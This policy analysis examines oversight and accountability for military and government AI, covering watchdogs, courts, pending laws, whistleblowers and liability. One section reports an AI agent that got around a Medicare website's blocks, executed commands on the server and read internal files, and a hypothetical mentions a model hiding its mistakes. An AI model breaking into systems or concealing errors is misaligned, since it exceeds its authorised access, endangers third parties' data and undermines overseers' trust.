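The department's inspector general is closer to daily operations, and the office's staff can read classified files, subpoena documents from contractors and take testimony under oath. But the defence secretary can stop an audit or investigation that touches operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters if he decides national security requires it. He must then explain the decision to Congress. The inspector general's May review of civilian protection showed that staff had left and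 work had stopped, but the office had no power to restore either.

The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. An official who plans to rely on an inspector general should therefore find out who holds the post and whether that person holds it only in an acting capacity.

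### Courts and regulators

A federal judge can order the government to stop, which neither GAO nor an inspector general can do. But somebody has to sue and normally has to show that the government's action harmed them. This was easy for Anthropic, which could point to a public order and lost business. It's much harder for someone whose name an AI system has put on a secret watchlist. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and human rights groups, couldn't prove that the government had monitored them.

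Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that government secrecy prevents plaintiffs from finding out about the training data, decision-making processes and even the uses of national security AI. The government can also claim that evidence is a state secret. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1953, when widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

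Regulators can question companies much more easily than they can question armies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The commission can make such demands without first accusing a company of breaking the law. But it has no authority over how the Defense Department uses a model, and the United States has no regulator that specialises in military AI.

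### Project Meridian

A lawsuit over a Pentagon advisory panel shows how a court can intervene before outsiders know much about the panel's work. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare and the weapons it will require. He named three co-leaders: Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Emil Michael oversees the project, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, manages the daily work. The panel must deliver a public report of up to 30 pages, plus classified annexes, by 28 January 2027, according to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026).

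Musk's company SpaceX won more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, mostly to build and launch military satellites. It also owns xAI, whose models the department has cleared for classified networks. The plaintiffs put Anduril's Pentagon contracts at about $25 billion. Both men's companies could therefore profit from the panel's advice on what the armed forces should buy.

Three watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight, sued on 2 November under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The 1972 law requires panels with outside members to have a charter, a balanced membership and, with some exemptions, open meetings and records. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*, the groups allege that the department published neither a charter nor any notice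 of meetings, although the panel had met at least twice. They say 19 of its 21 members come from the private sector. They want the court to halt the panel and stop the department from using its advice until the panel complies with the law.

The Pentagon says that MITRE, rather than the co-leaders, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and that safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. It is sensible to consult the people who build rockets and drones, since they know what will soon be possible. The 1972 law allows this as long as others balance their views.

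MITRE's role could matter legally. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in another case about Cheney's task force, that outsiders who take part in a committee's meetings don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. The department might argue that Musk and Luckey only advise MITRE, but it would then have to explain why Hegseth put them in charge.

On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the department to preserve the project's emails, text messages, drafts, meeting notes and recordings, although the department had said its existing promises to keep records were enough. Jackson was worried about the documents MITRE held because the court had not seen MITRE's rules on how long it keeps them. She described the panel's activities as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel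 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

Her order protects the evidence but does not release it, and the panel can keep working. She has not yet decided whether the 1972 law applies. If she rules after 28 January, Hegseth may already have read the recommendations. She could still forbid the department to rely on them, but it would be hard to prove that an idea in next year's budget came from them.

### Laws that exclude national security

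Several of the main AI rules don't cover the uses where an error could do the most harm. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private company. Since February 2025 the act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in certain serious cases. An intelligence service that runs the same software only for national security is exempt. If detectives then borrow it for a murder inquiry, the act applies to that use, because the software is no longer used exclusively for national security.

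This exclusion follows from the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Each country can decide whether to write its own rules for military AI.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not cover national defence. Governments that join also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. Someone wrongly profiled by a security service might therefore have a claim under an older human rights treaty, but the AI convention adds little.

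The United States makes a similar division. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Its memo does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and military command but not routine administration. So these rules could apply to software that calculates a soldier's pay but not to Maven. The 2024 framework on national security AI was meant to cover the excluded systems, but its status is uncertain.

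Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a single public directive for AI across defence, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a project. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Outsiders can read the rules and ask which officer is responsible, which is harder at the Pentagon, where the tenets of responsible AI come from a memo. But the British directive is an internal policy that the ministry can rewrite, and it gives no outside body the power to enforce it.

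British law is stricter about surveillance than about military targeting. A minister who signs a warrant to intercept communications, or to collect them in bulk, also needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, except in urgent cases. Commissioners are current or former senior judges and can see the secret reasons for the request. An intelligence agency that wanted to search intercepted messages with AI would still need that warrant. No judge approves a military target list. Doing so would be difficult during a battle, but a judge could more easily review the procedure for drawing up the list beforehand.

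### Promises and laws for developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton could put considerable pressure on the companies, since the government is a large customer. But he has conflicting interests, because the intelligence agencies he leads want to use these models as well as see them checked. Palantir did not sign, so the accord doesn't cover the company that integrates the Pentagon's best-known AI system.

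A voluntary agreement can start quickly and go further than a legislature would. For example, it can include an external auditor, which California's law on frontier models doesn't require. But a company can abandon its promise. In February 2025 Google dropped its published pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and nobody could take it to court for doing so.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is very little for a company worth almost $2 trillion, although a public finding that it had lied about safety might cost it more.

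New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has also passed legislation on developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these duties may not last.

None of these states can directly regulate the armed forces, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has started to hide its mistakes. California might learn of this if the problem met the law's definition of a serious incident, and the warning could help a general who uses the same model. But if the model works as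 designed and the general uses it to choose targets badly, the state has no say.

### The unfinished defence bill

The NDAA for fiscal 2027 could do more than the accord or the state laws, because it would bind the Defense Department itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require that people be able to supervise autonomous and AI systems, intervene and take manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could use those records after a strike like the one in Minab.

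Besides banning AI in nuclear launch decisions, the draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer abolish the review by rewriting a directive. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure the systems work against enemies who adapt. But the administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

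Both chambers want the department to collect reports of AI failures. The Senate's repository would include near misses, while the House programme would also track vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This overlap makes some version more likely to survive, but it will help outsiders only if the final text also gives Congress or GAO access to the reports.

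The protection against surveillance is less certain. The Senate draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers this ban less specific than rival proposals. One of them, described in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office, would explicitly prohibit the department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance. The difference could matter for purchased location data, which current law does not clearly address, because a department's lawyers could interpret a general ban as allowing its use.

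The bill had not become law by 3 December. The House had passed its version in July, but the full Senate had never debated its own. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that negotiators were working on a compromise and that Senate leaders had taken a first step towards combining it with a stopgap funding bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers feared the NDAA would fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over Iran and spending. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January, both versions will expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again.

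An official in early December 2026 therefore faces this mixture of rules:

| Rule | In force? | Does it reach military or intelligence use? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Yes, with some deadlines as late as 2028 | Yes, for the Defense Department |
| Fiscal 2027 NDAA | No | It would |
| White House accord | Signed, but unenforceable | Only by improving the developers' own controls |
| California law | Yes | Only indirectly, through reports on models |
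| New York law | From 1 January 2027 | Only indirectly, through reports on models |
| White House budget office memo | Issued in April 2025 | Not for national security systems |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Not if the use is exclusively for security or defence |
| UK defence AI directive | Yes, as internal policy | Yes, for the Ministry of Defence |

### People who report from inside

Outside bodies often don't know what to ask until someone inside tells them. Suppose an analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has handled Maven's computer-vision models, learns that managers have hidden a detector's error rate. She could go to prison for giving the classified details to a newspaper, but she can lawfully report an "urgent concern", which covers serious abuses and false statements to Congress but not disagreements over policy.

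A whistleblower at an intelligence agency first takes her complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can still approach the committees, but she must first give notice and must follow the agency's instructions for contacting them securely. The agency therefore learns of her complaint before Congress does. The law forbids reprisals, including revoking her security clearance, but if the agency revokes it anyway, her appeal stays mostly within the executive branch.

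The procedure can take much longer than three weeks. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a classified complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had not reached Congress after about eight months. Her office called the complaint baseless, but a warning about a faulty target detector would be of little use after the same delay.

A separate law protects employees of defence contractors from dismissal if they tell Congress, an inspector general, GAO or certain other officials about gross mismanagement of a contract, a breach of law related to it, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and it makes an exception for intelligence agency work, where other rules apply.

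Much worrying behaviour at an AI company fits none of these categories. If a manager deletes the line that makes a model admit uncertainty, there may be no breach of the law, and an engineer who sees it would have to persuade an investigator that the change was specifically dangerous. California's law protects some employees at frontier developers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The danger they report must generally be catastrophic, which the law defines partly as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law offers little help to an engineer in another team who worries about a strike that might kill 20 people.

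Company contracts can also discourage staff from speaking up. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after a public outcry. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would protect AI company staff who report serious dangers or breaches of law. Until such a bill passes, a ministry can provide some of this protection in its own contracts by requiring the supplier to tell staff where they may report classified concerns and to waive any agreement that would stop them.

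### Protecting secrets without preventing checks

The main objection to outside checks is that they leak secrets and slow down defence. If an enemy read that a detector fails in heavy rain, it would know when to move its launchers. A commander who had to wait for a committee could lose a battle. These are good reasons not to publish test results immediately or ask Congress to approve individual strikes, but most of the checks described here don't require either.

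Outside bodies can do their checks before a system enters service or after an operation, when nobody is waiting to fire. The 30-day notices of waivers already work this way. They cause no delay, but they can't prevent a bad first use, so testers and commanders still have to do that.

Congress and GAO can solve most of the secrecy problem by using staff with security clearances. Assigning 50 of them to examine Maven would add one person for every 2,000 existing users. The risk would grow by more than that ratio suggests, because overseers would see weaknesses collected in one place, while most users see only their own work. Still, a small team with a secure reading room would be much easier to watch than 100,000 users. Some of the most damaging leaks have come from people the executive branch itself had cleared, including Edward Snowden, a contractor, and Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted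 secret documents online in 2022 and 2023.

Closed committees have a different weakness in that they may hear only the government's side. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance long heard almost entirely from government lawyers and granted nearly all their requests. In 2015 Congress made it easier for the court to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in important cases. A committee that reviews military AI could likewise hear from a cleared engineer whose job is to challenge the department's account.

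Publication can wait until a weakness no longer matters. But the law should set the date, or give the decision to someone outside the department, because officials can otherwise postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely. The unpublished inquiry into Minab shows how easily that happens. The department can immediately publish facts that would not help an enemy hide a launcher, such as the number of waivers, the number of confirmed errors and whether it has adopted an auditor's recommendations.

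For an American military AI system, the powers are currently divided like this:

| Who | What they can ask for | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator in the minority | Anything, but officials can refuse | Some classified briefings | Nothing alone |
| A committee majority | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Most classified material, with tight limits on some programmes | Little directly, but it can propose bans and cuts |
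| Congress as a whole | Regular reports, by law | What its committees obtain | A programme or use, by law or by refusing money |
| GAO | Most agency records | Classified files, except some intelligence records | Nothing |
| The department's inspector general | Records, and testimony from contractors | Classified files, unless the secretary blocks the inquiry | Nothing |
| A federal judge | Evidence relevant to a case | Secret evidence in private, if the government doesn't successfully withhold it | An unlawful act, once someone with standing sues |
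| The FTC | Information from companies | Company records | Unlawful business practices, but not military use |
| California's attorney general | Information about breaches of state law | Company reports and evidence | A company's breach, but not military use |
| An auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the company agreed to | Whatever the company shows | Nothing |
| An employee who reports wrongdoing | Nothing | Whatever the job already reveals | Nothing, but the report can lead others to act |

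## Establishing who answers when something goes wrong

An outside body that obtains the records of a failed operation still has to decide who should answer for it. Suppose the launcher detector labels a bus as a missile launcher, an officer accepts the label, and a drone strike kills the passengers. The people who trained, sold, approved and used the software can each blame the others.

### From the failure to a consequence

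The unit should first save the video, the record of what the screen showed, the activity logs and a copy of the exact software version. A routine update the next morning could overwrite the model that made the mistake. The developer and the integrator hold the training data and their own internal messages, so they need a written order to preserve both. Someone who had no part in the strike should hold the copies.

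Other units using the same detector need to hear about the error within hours, since it may soon mislabel another bus. The passengers' families and the oversight body should hear as soon as the basic facts are clear, even if the cause is still unknown.

Investigators can then reconstruct what each person did, which is much quicker if every decision had a named owner. For each person they need to know whether he or she could have foreseen this kind of harm, and could have prevented it. In the invented case, they might find this:

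| Person | What they did | Could they foresee the harm? | Could they prevent it? | Fitting consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | Trained the detector on very few buses, and reported the gap | Yes | No, her manager controlled the budget for data | None |
| Her manager | Hid the report from the ministry | Yes | Yes | Dismissal, perhaps prosecution |
| Integrator's designer | Removed a "low confidence" mark to tidy the screen | Probably | Yes | Correction, perhaps a warning |
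| Ministry's approving official | Skipped the trials on buses to meet a deadline | Yes | Yes | Removal from the post |
| Commander | Demanded 200 reviews an hour from each officer | Yes | Yes | Loss of command |
| Approving officer | Accepted the label after 15 seconds | Hardly | Hardly, at that pace | Better training and a slower pace |

The officer who clicked "approve" was closest to the deaths but had the least power to prevent them.

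Investigators also have to separate error from recklessness. Roughly, people are negligent if they take less care than a competent person would, and reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without good reason. The psychologist James Reason recommended a "substitution test", in which investigators consider whether a similarly trained person in the same position would probably have done the same. If most officers working at that pace accept labels in 15 seconds, punishing this one won't prevent the same mistake from happening again.

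The right consequence depends on its purpose. Correcting the software protects future victims, and dismissal removes somebody who can't be trusted with the job. Excluding a supplier makes sense if the company as a whole hid the fault, but it leaves the ministry without the product. Prosecution should be for people who lied or were reckless. Compensation doesn't require a culprit, so it needn't wait for the other measures. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but by then the families had waited nearly eight years.

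### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for an internal test. When the website blocked its requests, the agent tried other approaches until one worked, according to The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026).

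Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

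| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| About 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its agents' past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
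| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 145 |

OpenAI's 30 days of silence are easier to criticise than the 54 days before them, because OpenAI already knew about the problem when the 30 days began. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning first. If it had written on 11 August and the agency had still taken five days to react, the portal would have gone offline on 16 August, a month earlier than it did.

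The government was slow too. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to notice the email and marked the incident as "low" impact. Its security chief also told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. That agreement would have let the company and the agency, which both had reason to be embarrassed, jointly control when Australians found out.

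The agency's own record of reporting breaches is poor. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that it notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven years, and in 71 per cent of cases it did so 50 days or more after learning of the breach. Those breaches involved personal information, so the comparison with OpenAI's 30 days isn't exact, but a reporting deadline should bind agencies as well as companies.

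#### What the October hearing established

Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon began by apologising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

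According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before telling anyone, which explains the delay but not who decided on it.

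Kwon also agreed that nobody might have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. That makes it hard to design a penalty. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $10 million, and that a concealed incident has a 5 per cent chance of coming out. Concealment is then the cheaper choice unless its penalty exceeds:

$10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million

A regulator can lower that figure by treating prompt reports leniently or by getting better at finding concealed incidents.

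#### What has happened since

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* list Services Australia among the bodies that would take part, so the agency helped assess its own response. The government released the recommendations in November but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator with power to penalise developers that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. None of this is binding yet, and ministers expect to legislate in 2027. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI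 Medicare Breach* (2026), and the published text gives no start date.

Nobody has been charged, and it seems unlikely that anyone will be. In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". But the federal police told the inquiry they had not started investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article says the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that.

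A prosecution would be difficult anyway. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't hold intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person or the company had the required intent or knowledge, even though nobody had directed what the agent did. The review therefore suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Prosecutors would have to show that a model the company developed engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

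### Why blame goes missing or lands on the wrong person

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Thompson would judge each official's own contribution rather than blame whoever is in charge or everyone collectively. He would excuse people who acted under compulsion or couldn't reasonably have known better, but not people who argued that someone else would have done the same thing.

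Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that responsibility for software failures is hard to assign when many people built the software. She added that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

In the bus case, Thompson's approach works well, since investigators can say what each of the six people knew and could change. It works less well when the division of labour prevents anyone from foreseeing the harm. One team may know that the detector confuses buses with launchers, while another knows that the province's roads are full of buses, so neither team's engineers could have predicted the deaths. Investigators should then question the manager who was supposed to make sure the two teams talked to each other.

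#### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can control, but the maker of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do after training. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon commits an atrocity nobody ordered, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and we can't meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because somebody must be responsible for each death in war.

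Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that engineers already build things to an accepted level of risk. If a weapon fails more often than that level allows, somebody built, approved or used it badly. If it stays within that level, a death it causes may be a tragic accident for which nobody deserves blame, as sometimes happens with older weapons. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that blame is only one form of responsibility. A developer who couldn't have predicted a failure can still explain it, apologise, pay for the damage and fix the product.

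The critics are mostly right about the Medicare case. OpenAI's engineers could have foreseen that an agent trained to find answers might try to get around a refusal, though they probably couldn't have predicted that it would break into that particular portal. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, the founder of a security company, points out that people give an agent its task, tools and access. The engineers could have restricted the requests the agent could send, or set an alarm for repeated refusals.

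A gap in accountability remains when a system fails in a way its makers had no reason to expect. Such gaps tend to shrink with experience. The first developer whose agent attacks a stranger's website can perhaps claim surprise, but no developer plausibly can after the incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026.

#### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling. Public accounts focused more on the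 pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

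Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber's engineers could foresee that a person with almost nothing to do for hours would lose concentration, and they could have designed the car accordingly. The same reasoning applies to an officer who approves hundreds of targets in a shift.

### When courts assumed the computer was right

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when investigators trust software and its engineers too much. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Horizon sometimes reported that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that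 relied on Horizon data.

Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A sub-postmaster who said a shortfall was false therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

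Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence in support of Horizon in several cases, including the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had not told the courts about bugs he knew of, and so had breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he hadn't understood what that duty required. The Post Office took about seven years to disclose Clarke's advice to people it had prosecuted.

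In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in Horizon cases with a single Act. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The sub-postmasters were an extreme case of a moral crumple zone, because many had done nothing wrong. An officer accused after a drone strike could be in a similar position if the only evidence against him is a log entry indicating that the software displayed a warning. He should get access to the error reports and test results, and the organisation that holds the records should have to prove they are reliable. The court also needs an expert who doesn't work for the developer. Fujitsu's engineers knew Horizon best,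 but admitting its faults would have damaged their employer's business.

### What American law asks of builders

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

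1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government can choose a riskier design for military reasons, and that suppliers would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. This "government contractor defence" is reasonable for a hatch, which stays the same once the government has approved the drawings, but less so for an AI model.

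A requirement to find 95 per cent of launchers sets a performance target and leaves the design to the developer. The developer could more plausibly claim the defence if officials had examined the training data, tested one fixed version and accepted its known weaknesses. Their review would have to be substantive, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that a mere signature on drawings did not count as approval. That case concerned five Navy divers who died in a faulty submarine chamber.

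The second condition should fail if the developer installs new weights without approval, because the government accepted a different version of the model. A rule that approval lapses after every change therefore also protects a careful supplier, which can show exactly which version the government approved. The outcome is less clear if the contract allows automatic updates. The developer could argue that the government agreed to them, and the victims could reply that nobody approved the update that caused the harm.

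The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never tests its detector on buses has nothing to disclose. The False Claims Act partly closes this loophole by letting the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that makes false claims for payment, including claims made in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. *Boyle* also gives little guidance on faults discovered after delivery, which is when a software developer learns most, but a contract can require the supplier to report new faults for as long as anyone uses the system.

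#### Combat and secrecy

Suits over combat face further obstacles. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, victims' relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. US law bars suits against the government over combat, and the court extended that protection to the companies. The law also generally bars suits against the government over injuries suffered abroad. Families of the children killed in Minab would probably face the same obstacles.

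Even American plaintiffs can lose because of secrecy. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Families sued the makers of the Phalanx, an automatic gun meant to shoot down such missiles, alleging that it was defective. In 1992 another appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would have exposed state secrets. A suit over a targeting model could easily be dismissed for the same reason.

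So the families of the bus passengers probably could not rely on a lawsuit. A legislature could instead set up a fund that pays victims without a trial, and have a judge with access to secret files decide what the supplier should contribute.

### What officers answer for

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, applies this doctrine to a commander who knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

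The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI badly because it requires someone under the commander to have committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and an officer who honestly believed that a bus was a launcher usually hasn't either. Commanders could still be responsible for their own decisions, such as continuing to use a detector after two reports that it was confusing buses with launchers. Their responsibility also depends on what they could have foreseen, and they can reasonably be expected to read error reports even if they can't be expected to understand the model's weights.

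Military discipline covers much that isn't a war crime, including negligent failure to perform a duty, but the penalties are often mild. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's targeting system had directed the crew to an empty field, so they picked out the hospital by eye because it resembled the description of their target. The US military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. It charged nobody with a crime because it found that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. It disciplined no one for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

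Those outcomes may be fair to individuals misled by equipment and bad information. They are harder to defend if the senior people who chose the equipment and procedures also face no consequences.

### Holding individuals or the organisation liable

#### Licences and signatures

Bridge designers usually need a licence, which they can lose. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The manufacturer had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a crucial joint, and the engineers responsible for the design had approved the change without checking it properly. Two of them lost their Missouri licences. An official who approves a model update without testing it makes a similar mistake.

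Most software engineers have no licence to lose. An American licensing exam for them began in 2013 and ended in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. A licence could give an engineer a professional reason to resist a manager, because codes for licensed engineers put public safety first. But a licensing board needs an agreed standard of good work, and nobody has a calculation for language models equivalent to the one engineers use to work out how much weight a joint will bear.

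Requiring signatures is more practical. An engineer can honestly sign the statement "I read the results of the 3,000 trials, and the detector met the limit on false labels," but nobody can honestly sign a statement that a model is safe. Investigators can prove it if the engineer made her statement up, and she has a good defence if it was true and the detector failed anyway.

#### A duty to refuse

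Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and some people want a similar duty for engineers. Such a duty would help when a manager tells an engineer to delete failed trials, because she would know what was wrong with the order and could refuse it. It would help less with a general-purpose model, since the engineer who trains it may never learn that an army uses it to choose targets. Without protection from dismissal, an engineer would also have to choose between losing her job and breaking the law.

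#### Liability for executives

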